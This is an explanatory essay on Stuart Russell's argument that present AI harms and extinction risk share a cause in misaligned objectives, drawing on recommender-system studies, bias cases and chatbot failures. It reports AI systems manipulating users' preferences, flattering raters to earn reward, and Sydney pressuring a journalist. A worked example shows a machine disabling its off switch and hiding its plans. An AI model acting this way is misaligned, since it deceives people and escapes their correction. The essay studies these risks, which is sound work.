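# Stuart Russell's reply to the claim that extinction risk distracts from the present harms of AI

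## The dispute of 2023 and what Russell said

In 2023, researchers, executives and commentators argued publicly about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserved most concern. Some warned of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Others pointed to present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, disinformation and manipulation through social media. Many of these critics also raised the distraction objection, that concern about extinction takes attention or resources away from present harms.

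Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely read AI textbooks. For about a decade before the dispute, he had worked on what he calls the problem of control, which is how people can keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. He raised extinction risk and the present harms of AI in the same testimony and interviews, and he presented the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as an early case of the fault that could later cause humans to lose control.

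### Two documents and the objection to them

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Russell signed the letter, though he told CNN that he had not helped write it. In a podcast interview for the World Economic Forum, recorded within weeks of the letter, he said he signed because the technology was moving faster than governments do, and a pause would let regulation catch up.

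On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell signed this too. The other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and several heads of AI companies.

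The distraction objection that followed has three versions, and an answer to one need not answer the others. The first concerns attention. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued that human attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. Public debate therefore centres on a few worries at a time, and one as severe as extinction can crowd out surveillance or biased decisions even if nobody intends it. The researchers also claimed that putting extinction first may impair work on known harms, but that putting known harms first does not impair work on extinction risk. According to Andrew Ng's *Existential Risk?* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender called AI doomsaying a huge distraction from real harms, including discrimination, data theft and labour exploitation.

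Competition for money, laws and researchers' time is a separate matter from competition for public attention, since a society can discuss one problem while funding work on another. Richards and colleagues pointed out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that funding has to follow declared priorities. They compared the case with asteroids. A large impact could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing one because it is improbable and other problems are more urgent. They also described how the two agendas could conflict. Limits on the open-source release of AI models make sense if the aim is to prevent a runaway system, but they could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

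The asteroid comparison depends heavily on the probability of extinction being low. Richards and colleagues thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because machines still need people to mine, ship and build for them. Anyone who thinks it much more likely will divide the budget differently, and will then disagree with them more about forecasts than about distraction.

The last version of the claim concerns who gains. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied on the day of the statement with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They observed that AI industry leaders had signed the statement, and that the rules these leaders proposed against future rogue systems would cement their own power. Ng added that regulators who spend time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for data privacy, transparency or antitrust law, all of which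 could cost technology companies money. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped to construct the statement and collect signatures, answered the suspicion of an industry ploy in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They noted that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. That is a fair reply to a charge about motive, but it doesn't settle who would benefit.

These critics did not want research on extinction risk to end. Richards and colleagues expected some of it to bring immediate benefits, such as ways to detect manipulative behaviour that emerges without any engineer intending it. They considered extinction improbable and thought that society might well prevent it by dealing with the more probable harms. Lazar and colleagues made a similar point when they asked why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work on the AI it already has. Both sides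 therefore accepted some overlap between the two kinds of work but disagreed about which should take priority.

### The standard model and the King Midas problem

Russell's case starts from a definition of intelligence. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he explained that AI researchers long ago borrowed this definition from philosophy and economics. They consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model and finds the same approach in control theory, statistics and economics.

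Russell's everyday example is a navigation app that finds a driver a route to the airport. The example can be extended to show what can go wrong. If the developers score routes by travel time alone, and a street past a primary school saves forty seconds, the app will send every driver down that street. The objective leaves out something the parents at the school want. The app is working correctly by the measure it was given, and a better app with fresher traffic data would find more such streets.

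Russell uses the name "King Midas problem" for the harm that follows when a machine achieves a wrongly specified objective. In the Greek myth, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. Such an objective is misaligned, meaning that it differs from what the people affected want. Better engineering usually reduces the harm from an ordinary defect, but a more capable machine can do more harm if its objective is misaligned, because it comes closer to achieving something people should not have asked for. Misuse differs from both because a person uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally, and the system may do exactly what that person wants.

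Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to imitate human writing. Russell thinks the models may acquire human goals in the process, such as persuading a reader, without anyone having chosen those goals or being able to find out what they are. He considers this worse than the Midas case, in which people at least know what they asked for. "Misaligned objective" therefore has to cover goals that nobody wrote down as well as goals that people specified badly.

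### Russell's statements in order

On 2 April 2023 Russell defended the pause letter in *The Guardian*. According to a summary by his own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023), he argued that governments must step in if big technology firms refuse to see the risks. In the World Economic Forum interview that same spring, the host asked whether he worried more about a bad actor with a powerful tool or about a tool that goes rogue. For the systems of the day, Russell chose the bad actor. He thought language models were poor at long-term planning and was "not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue", whereas a propagandist could already have one write a million pieces of disinformation, each fitted to a single reader. He also answered a charge other than distraction. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, had called people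 like him prophets of doom, and Russell replied that they were not predicting doom, only saying that somebody needs to work on containment.

CNN published its interview on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement. When the conversation turned to risks, Russell said he would start with the present. He began with recommender systems, which choose what each user of a platform reads or watches, and said they had probably done the most damage so far. He went on to disinformation, race or gender discrimination in software that filters job applications, automated blackmail, and effects on employment and education. Then he turned to "this general phenomenon of what we call misalignment". If systems grow more capable while their objectives stay misaligned, he said, the result is in effect a chess match between humanity and a machine.

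In the edited interview, Russell did not classify the harms he had just listed as misalignment. The word "general" could suggest that they are all instances of it, but he introduced misalignment with "Then there is", which could also introduce one more item on the list. Some of the harms would not fit, such as software that reads a victim's email and sends blackmail demands, because that software is doing what the blackmailer wants.

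Russell removed the ambiguity for one of the harms, manipulation, on 25 July, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee with Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. His written testimony has one part on the risks of existing systems, including bias, manipulation, disinformation and employment, and a later part on general-purpose AI, meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in every area. A short passage in the later part links the two. It calls recommender systems "an early example" of the King Midas problem because they learn to manipulate people in trying to maximise clicks or engagement. Russell adds that these are very simple algorithms, and that more intelligent systems could pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people about their intentions in order to achieve the objective they already have. The eventual result would be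 loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built.

He was briefer in person. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he listed the recognised risks in a sentence, offered to discuss any of them, and said that most of his work over the past decade had been on control. The senators took up the offer, and he gave detailed answers to their early questions about elections, labels for AI-generated material and researchers' access to social media data.

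Russell (2023) submitted his last statement of the year, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, to a Senate forum on 6 December titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The topic would have allowed him to leave out present harms, but he listed them, called them serious, and referred back to the remedies he had outlined in July. He then introduced the problem of control with the caveat "Without wishing to imply that the harms from existing AI systems should be neglected", and asked for "adequate attention" to it. This is a smaller request than the "global priority" of the sentence he had signed in May, and a critic could grant it while conceding very little. Richards and colleagues attacked the larger phrase, arguing that a global priority must by definition make something else a lower priority.

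However, Russell does not rank the two concerns equally. Market Realist reported that at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026 he again spoke of immediate problems such as job losses and surveillance, and then of a greater risk, "AI systems themselves taking control".

### The argument in four steps

Russell framed none of these statements as a rebuttal of the distraction objection, and the caveat of December comes closest to one. His reply, the shared-cause argument, is therefore a reconstruction from things he said for other purposes. It runs as follows:

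1. Many present harms come from misaligned objectives. (He states this for recommender systems and for some chatbot output. The general claim is reconstructed.)
2. The same fault in more capable systems could cost humans control. (Stated.)
3. So work on one problem helps with the other. (Stated in one direction only, from rules on misbehaviour today to research on control. The other direction is reconstructed.)
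4. So the two concerns need not compete. (Reconstructed, although he asks for law that serves both.)

The "many" in premise 1 goes beyond what Russell said. In the testimony, he applies the King Midas problem, among present harms, only to recommender systems, and he traces bias mostly to other causes. In the World Economic Forum interview he goes somewhat further, blaming chatbots' racist remarks and invented citations on their goal of producing plausible text rather than beneficial text. But in a 2014 article quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Russell wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". That describes two problems with different causes, and the first looks more like misuse or concentrated power than a misaligned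 objective.

Russell states premise 2 more plainly than the others, but it requires more than a repeat of the same fault. A recommender system that manipulates its users isn't necessarily resisting its engineers, who can rewrite it whenever their employer lets them. To resist, a system would have to be able to foresee that someone might switch it off or change it, and plan to prevent it. Russell claims that a sufficiently intelligent system would have this ability, and that a fixed objective would give it a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off.

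The reply to the critics depends mostly on premise 3, but Russell states only the half of it that they already accept. At the end of the July hearing he recommended removing from the market any system that breaks certain rules. This would protect the public, he said, and would also stimulate research on making AI "well understood, predictable, controllable". Here, addressing present harms also helps with future ones, much as Richards and colleagues hoped. To answer the distraction objection, the argument has to show the reverse, that people who worry about extinction produce work that helps today's job applicants or social media users. A shared cause does not guarantee that. A platform might repair its recommender system by changing what it measures, and engineers could learn nothing from the repair about a machine that resists correction.

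Brauner and Chan had heard the distraction objection more often than any other. They answered explicitly that present harms and extinction risk "share a common core", a view that has to be pieced together from what Russell said. In their account, the core includes the inability to design systems that reliably behave as intended, which is close to Russell's diagnosis, but also competitive pressure and weak accountability, which lead companies to release systems without enough checks. They conceded that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk.

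On premise 4, Russell asked the Senate for regulation "capable of adapting to these increasing risks while responding to present harms", and he put urgent rules for current problems first among his five headings for government action. One person can hold both concerns and draft a programme for both. But a legislature or a funding agency may not be able to pursue both without neglecting one, because two lines of work that help each other may still draw on the same budget. None of the four premises addresses the version of the objection about company power. Rules against rogue AI could entrench the largest firms even if Russell is right about the cause of every harm on his list.

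## Recommender systems, Russell's main example

Recommender systems are Russell's own example of the King Midas problem, so the shared-cause argument should be strongest here. He thinks the algorithms have learned to change the people who use them, which goes further than the familiar complaint that social media feeds are full of angry posts.

### How a system rewarded for clicks could learn to change people

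A platform trains its recommender system to maximize clicks or another measure of engagement, such as viewing time. The system can get more clicks by finding items that a user already likes, or by showing items that gradually turn the user into someone who clicks more often. The reward is the same either way because it depends only on the number of clicks.

In his July 2023 testimony, Russell wrote that theoretical analysis and simulations suggest recommender systems succeed by changing users' behaviour over a long period, rather than by learning what suits them. The change makes users more predictable, so the system can show them fewer items they will ignore.

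Russell expects polarization to follow because people with extreme views are easier to predict. A committed partisan will usually click on a partisan headline, while a person with mixed opinions may or may not. A system that does better when users are predictable would therefore push people towards the extremes, even though it has no political preference. He told CNN that people would start out in the middle and end up somewhere at the extremes. He cited no study to show that people with extreme views are more predictable and relied on common sense instead.

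An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a platform will show a user 100 items, either all agreeable or all extreme. Agreeable items have a click rate of 10%, which gives 10 clicks. Extreme items put the user off at first, so the first 20 have a click rate of 6% and give 1.2 clicks. By then the user has changed, and the other 80 have a click rate of 15% and give 12 clicks. The total for extreme items is 13.2 clicks.

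A system that plans over all 100 items picks the extreme content. A system that looks only at the next click compares a 10% chance of a click on agreeable content with a 6% chance on extreme content, so it picks agreeable content every time and never changes the user. Over *n* items, where *n* is more than 20, extreme content gives 1.2 + 0.15(*n* − 20) clicks and agreeable content gives 0.1*n*. The two are equal at 36 items, so a system that plans over fewer items than that picks agreeable content.

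The system can do this without a concept of persuasion, but it needs data in which users who saw a run of extreme items later clicked more, and a training method that gives the early items credit for the later clicks. Russell's account therefore depends on long-horizon optimization, meaning training that rewards a system for results far in the future.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses shortening the system's horizon as a remedy, on the theory that opinions change too slowly for a short-sighted system to learn how to influence them. That would remove the incentive to change users, but the system could still change them by accident. If extreme content had a click rate of 11% from the start, for example, the system would show it for the immediate clicks, and the user would still change.

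### The simulations behind the testimony

Note 18 of the testimony cites a single paper for the theory and simulations, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), which Russell co-authored. Its users are all simulated. The researchers represent each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more engagement the item produces. At each step the recommender offers a selection and the user picks an item with some randomness. The user's preference then moves towards one that would be more convenient to hold, given what the recommender seems likely to offer next.

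Carroll and colleagues also made the simulated users choose less randomly near two points on the circle. A recommender gets more engagement from users there because it can rely on them to pick the closest match. The researchers therefore built the reward for predictability into the simulation themselves.

They trained one recommender, which they call myopic, to maximize engagement at the next step only. They trained a second to maximize engagement over the whole interaction, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They scored the items users chose by the preferences those users held at the time, and again by their preferences at the start. They also trained a version of the second recommender with a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

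| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | Same items by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system got about 31% more engagement than the myopic one, and it moved users into one small part of the circle. They ended up choosing items that, on balance, would have had almost no appeal to them at the start. The myopic system moved users in the same direction but less strongly. In another test, the long-horizon system was trained only on a model of users built from records of past choices, and it still learned to shift them. A platform could train a system the same way using its own records.

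So if there is a way to make users more predictable, a long-horizon system can find it. The simulation can't show that such a way exists with real people. Carroll and colleagues had chosen a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. The simulation doesn't test polarization either, since no direction on a circle is more extreme than another.

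Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) came closer to that in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, and consistently learned to polarize its simulated users. But they too had to decide how those users would respond to recommendations, and they left more realistic responses to future work.

Russell writes only that the simulations "suggest" manipulation, but in the later passage on the King Midas problem he states the manipulation as fact.

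### What ranking does to real feeds and real users

Russell's account requires a ranking system to select content because of how that content will affect the user's later behaviour. A system could favour divisive content without changing anyone's attitudes, or change attitudes without having learned to do so, and neither would meet this requirement.

There is good evidence that ranking by engagement favours divisive content, at least on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a study funded by Russell's research centre, compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets in random order. The algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more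 hostile to the other political side, in each case by a modest 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the gap in expressed anger was much larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. The comparison tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so a taste for angry accounts can't by itself explain the result.

However, the result can be explained without Russell's mechanism. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 worked by predicting whether a user would engage with a tweet, for instance by replying to it or lingering on it. That resembles the short-sighted system in the example, which compares click rates one item at a time. Such a system would show hostile tweets because people already react to them.

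The company's own testing could still introduce a longer horizon. Platforms test rival versions of an algorithm on their users and look for the ones that keep people coming back. Staff and software together might then select for slow changes in users that no single ranking decision is meant to produce. Carroll and colleagues also described training algorithms for long-term results as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. But the Twitter study looked at feeds at one point in time, so it could not detect such a process.

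The early evidence on attitudes went against Russell's prediction. On 25 July 2023 he told the Senate that the secrecy of social media companies made large-scale experiments impossible. Two days later, *Science* published such an experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Over up to three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. They needed the cooperation of Meta, which owns both platforms, and this partly supports Russell's complaint about access.

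An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) may explain that null result. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran it without the company's involvement and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching the algorithm on for people who had previously used the chronological feed increased their engagement and moved their views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people who already had it had no comparable effect.

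The researchers traced the difference to the accounts people followed. Users who got the algorithm began following conservative activists, and users whose algorithm was switched off kept following the accounts they already had. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, like those on Facebook and Instagram, could therefore miss an earlier effect. But the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

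This partly supports Russell. A deployed algorithm changed political views, and the change did not reverse when the algorithm was turned off. But affective polarization, or hostility towards the opposing party, did not change. Users moved in one political direction, that of the content X's algorithm promoted, whereas Russell had expected them to move from the middle to the extremes.

Researchers did change affective polarization when they rearranged feeds themselves. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. After a week, participants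 who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on a scale of 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

In the largest and longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people either to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms for six months around the same election. Each algorithm worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. One added news from a range of credible outlets, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Together the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on empathy with the other side or on support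 for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These effects are small for any one person, but they look larger against the long-run trend, in which affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year. The experiment may also understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension did not work on phones and gave people no reason to write different posts. Even so, the measured changes fall well short of what Russell described to CNN, people "living in different universes from each other".

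None of the field experiments tested whether a system had learned to manipulate people. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. set the rankings themselves, so they measured the effects of content, not what the platforms' own systems had learned. Gauthier et al. tested a platform's own algorithm, but an algorithm that only promotes whatever gets an immediate reaction could produce the same shift in views.

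In the invented example, the system shows content with a 6% click rate for the first 20 items when it could have shown content with a 10% rate. Better evidence would be a similar pattern in a platform's records, where the system repeatedly accepts fewer clicks from a certain kind of user at first and makes up the loss later. Engineers could then shorten the system's planning horizon and see whether the pattern disappears. Outsiders can't run either test on a commercial system without the company's help, so Russell's central claim remains plausible but unconfirmed.

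### Engineering error or business model

Even if the mechanism is real, a critic can argue that it has little to do with loss of control, because nothing has gone wrong for the platform's owner. Midas suffered from his own wish, whereas a platform that wanted engagement got it and sold advertising against it. On this view, the problem is how the company makes money, and better methods for specifying objectives wouldn't help because the system already has the objective the company wants.

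Russell's collaborators have sometimes described the problem as an error. In a 2020 Quanta Magazine article about Russell's ideas, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who later co-wrote the simulation paper with Russell, said that "a lot of engineers have made mistakes" with the incentives they give their systems. The article's main example was YouTube's algorithm, which was supposed to maximize viewing time and reportedly did so by recommending more and more extreme videos. As Milli and colleagues point out, later studies found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, so the example is weaker than it looked in 2020.

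"Mistake" is a fair word for a harm engineers did not foresee, but it fits less well once outsiders have pointed out the harm and the company keeps the same objective. But the article also reported that YouTube had struggled to fix its algorithm, which suggests some of the difficulty was technical.

Even so, the objective counts as misaligned, because the people it affects include the users. The Twitter study supports this reading. Twitter's internal tests showed that engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer, yet users valued the political tweets it selected less than those in a chronological feed. But "misaligned" then describes any product, such as cigarettes, that profits its maker at the customer's expense, and few people expect tobacco regulation to teach us much about controlling advanced AI.

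Russell's point that good motives would not be enough is better supported. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked their tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and partisanship fell, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A company that sincerely wanted to serve its users would still have to decide whether that was an improvement, so the problem of specifying the system's goal would remain if the business model changed. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell suggests that machines should learn people's "meta-preferences", their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable.

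The experiments also give some reason to doubt that a less divisive feed always costs the company money. With the alternative algorithms Stray and colleagues tested, people spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, but 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement on X. If X's own algorithm had already maximized the time people spent there, a less divisive feed should not have increased it. X's ranking may have served the company poorly too, which would be closer to an engineering error.

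The Facebook result fits the business explanation better. Time on a platform is also only a rough guide to revenue. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalty for shifting users' preferences cut the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

Owners may also have aims other than profit. Gauthier and colleagues noted that the political effects of X's feed depend on its owner's preferences. An owner who deliberately promoted one side's politics would be misusing the feed. Their experiment doesn't show that X's owner did this, and they cite earlier research that found the algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different ownership.

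Russell's closest reply is in the July testimony, where he wrote that recommender systems are "very simple algorithms, of course, but protected by very large corporations". He presumably meant to explain why such simple software has been so hard to correct. But in doing so he concedes that the resistance comes from the corporations rather than the software. The company can change the system's objective but may have commercial reasons not to, so the people who lack control are the users and legislators outside the company.

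This brings the example closer to the concerns of critics who worry mainly about the power of AI companies. A law limiting what platforms may optimize for could reduce the harm from recommender systems without progress on controlling more capable machines.

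## Biased decisions, false answers and loss of control

A recommender system has an easily named objective, such as clicks or viewing time. Most of the other harms on Russell's list have no such obvious objective behind them, and he attributes several to other kinds of causes.

### Bias and the cost of a mistake

Russell told the Senate in July 2023 that biased decisions have several causes. The data a system learns from may reflect historical prejudice or contain too few examples from some group. Developers may also misunderstand the social setting where people will use the system. He did not mention objectives among these causes.

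A year earlier, in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) had listed bias among the concerns about present AI and treated general-purpose AI as a separate subject. He thought the present concerns called for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, comparable to city planning. But he added that developers should judge a system by its real-world consequences rather than the accuracy of its predictions. Since such systems usually maximize accuracy, he comes close to saying that they have the wrong objective.

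Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, makes a better case for the shared cause. In 2015 a software engineer, Jacky Alciné, complained on Twitter that Google Photos had labelled him and a friend as gorillas. Russell admits that the exact origin of the error is unclear. But he thinks it almost certain that Google had trained the software to minimize a fixed loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each mistake, and that every mistake had the same penalty. Calling a person a gorilla would then have counted as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier.

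As an invented example, suppose classifier X makes 100 errors, 10 of them degrading, and classifier Y makes 150, none of them degrading. If every error counts as 1, X has the lower total, 100 against 150. If a degrading error counts as 100, X's total rises to 90 + 1,000 = 1,090, while Y's stays at 150. Y is the better choice whenever a degrading error is more than 6 times as bad as an ordinary one. Engineers with good data and no prejudice could still release X because their objective left out something that people care about, which is a small-scale version of the King Midas problem.

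Specifying the harm of each mistake would be hard. A service with 2,000 labels can mistake one thing for another in almost 4 million ways, each with its own level of harm. Russell proposes that the software treat these levels as uncertain. It could ask its designers whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking a person for an animal, and it could leave doubtful pictures unlabelled. Suppose that labelling a person as a gorilla counts as a harm of 100, and that the software is 99% sure a picture shows a gorilla, with a 1% chance that it shows a person. Posting the label then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so leaving the picture unlabelled is better if a missing label does less harm than that. Google seems to have chosen a cruder solution. By early 2018, its service reportedly would not label even a clear photo of a gorilla.

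Developers can train a model to treat some errors as worse than others. A hospital, for example, may want a model that treats a missed case of pneumonia as much worse than a false alarm. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examines two applications of this kind of training and finds that it can also backfire.

Russell's own list of causes includes another possible explanation for the gorilla label. If Google's training images included too few Black people, the software would have recognized them poorly however heavily Google penalized its errors. Heavier penalties would have made it more cautious, but it would have needed more photographs of Black people to become more accurate.

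Decisions learned from biased records are even harder to explain by a misaligned objective. Suppose a firm's managers turned down good female applicants for years, and the firm now trains a program on their decisions. Changing the penalty for errors won't help much, because the records label each of those rejections as correct. One could still call the objective misaligned, since the firm wanted good employees but trained the program to copy its managers' choices. But to fix the objective, somebody has to find out what the managers did, and better methods for specifying objectives can't supply that information.

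Russell complains that "fair" and "representative" have many definitions or none, which is partly the difficulty of stating what people want from a machine. But an accurate system can also serve an unjust purpose. Richards and colleagues gave the example of facial recognition that tracks individuals and limits their basic freedoms. Fewer errors would make such a system more oppressive, even though it would be doing what the government using it wanted.

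### Plausible answers and beneficial ones

The shared cause fits false and racist chatbot output better. In his World Economic Forum interview, Russell explained that developers train a language model to predict the next word in human writing. The model therefore learns to produce plausible text, the kind a person might have written in that context. Truth matters only so far as it makes the text more plausible.

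One user asked ChatGPT for documented cases of sexual harassment at universities. It made up an incident, named a real person as the offender and cited newspaper articles that did not exist. Russell pointed out that an invented citation is plausible because many articles cite newspapers. Racist remarks are also plausible, because people have written so many of them. He thought the goal should be beneficial output rather than plausible output. When the host objected that people disagree about what is beneficial, Russell replied that a single definition isn't necessary. That leaves much to settle, but a false accusation of harassment would not count as beneficial under almost any definition.

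Here the developers chose an objective, the machine achieved it, and the result harmed someone because the objective left out truth and safety. However, after training a model by imitation, developers also hire people to rank its answers and train it on the rankings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Russell compared this to saying "bad dog" and thought it could not easily fix a problem in the basic design.

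The rankings change the objective from what a person might write to what a rater would approve, but the new objective can be misaligned too. For instance, if raters prefer to hear that they are right, the model can earn higher ratings by flattering them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the sycophancy of recent OpenAI chat models as an example of this kind of failure.

Some false answers may have had little to do with objectives. In his July testimony, Russell cited evidence that ChatGPT at the time did not consult a coherent internal model of the world. It had stated that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger than the other. A system like this would make mistakes even if its only objective were to tell the truth, though it might then indicate when it was unsure.

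### Misuse and other causes

Deepfakes and influence campaigns are mostly misuse, which the shared cause does not explain. In December 2023 Russell cited an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States had cost about $20 million and would now cost closer to $1,000. A model that writes such propaganda is doing what its user wants, so making it follow the user's wishes more faithfully would improve the propaganda. Developers can train a model to refuse, but Russell noted that anyone can easily remove these safeguards from an open-source model.

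He also said that chatbots could influence opinion without a propagandist directing them. A model trained on human writing might acquire the goal of persuading people and gradually make hundreds of millions of users more hostile to China, for example. He presented this misaligned objective only as a possibility.

The shared cause does not explain job losses well either. Russell attributes them to AI systems that outperform people at a wide range of tasks, which is what employers want the systems to do.

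Russell recognizes that not every harm from AI comes from a machine with the wrong objective. With Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, he wrote *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's risks to society. According to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), *TASRA* sorts risks by whether anyone intends harm and by the nature of that intent.

Misuse could also lead to loss of control. In July 2023 Russell told the Senate that none of the safety methods he had listed would stop bad actors from deliberately deploying unsafe AI. In 2022 he had imagined a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safeguards from a powerful system and ends up destroying the world. He called this a hugely magnified version of today's problem with malicious software, and he was not optimistic about solving it. Malicious intent is thus a second link between present harms and loss of control. Someone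 who works against malicious software today may help prevent a future catastrophe without learning anything about how to specify a machine's objective.

### From simple algorithms to loss of control

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes resisting interference and gaining resources as ways for a machine to make sure that it achieves its objective. The resistance he expects from more intelligent systems therefore doesn't require a wish to survive or hostility to humans.

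Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of achieving its objective if people leave it alone, and no chance if they switch it off. If there is a 30% chance that they will switch it off, its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 90% = 63%. If it disabled the switch, the effort would lower its 90% chance to 85%, which is still better than 63%. A machine that simply picks the option with the best chance of success will therefore disable the switch. Getting more computing power or hiding the plan from anyone who might stop it could raise its chances further.

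An ordinary recommender system can't make this comparison. It chooses among posts and videos, and disabling a switch isn't one of its options.

Russell doubts that rules added afterwards would restrain a more capable machine with the wrong objective. In the Aventine podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he compared the problem to tax law. Governments have written tax laws for 6,000 years, and companies with clever lawyers still find ways around them because they don't want to pay. He concluded that the only solution is to design a machine that wants to pay its taxes.

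Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine can take this as evidence that its plan is bad, so it has a reason to let itself be switched off. He applies the same idea to photo labels. Software that is uncertain how bad a wrong label would be has a reason to ask questions or leave a picture unlabelled. Russell would treat a present harm and loss of control with the same change in design, which is some of the best evidence that they share a cause.

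In 2022 Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted". This does not cover the hidden goals that he later thought language models might absorb from human writing. In his July 2023 testimony, he gave the example of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Russell suggested that something in the conversation had activated one of these goals.

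A wrongly specified objective and an unknown one both lead a machine to pursue something people don't want, but they arise differently. Midas could have avoided his fate by making a better wish. Sydney's developers wanted a model that imitated human conversation, and if Russell is right, they got an unwanted goal along with it. Choosing their words more carefully would not have helped them much, because they would have had to find the goal inside the model, which nobody knew how to do. It is therefore a stretch to call these one fault, even if both count as misaligned objectives.

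The machine in the example with the switch has one fixed objective, but Russell expects language models to acquire inconsistent goals. A model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A system whose goals change with the conversation is harder to predict, but it has less reason to protect any one of them from interference.

### Physical limits and checkpoints

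Richards and colleagues argued that even a superintelligent machine would face physical obstacles to causing extinction. Species usually drive others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting or overconsuming them, or changing their environment, and the researchers thought none of these applied to AI as it stood. Because machines still depend on human labour, the researchers called each major step towards a fully automated economy a natural checkpoint, where people could notice the danger and intervene. Until the economy was fully automated, they expected a superintelligence to preserve the humans it depended on.

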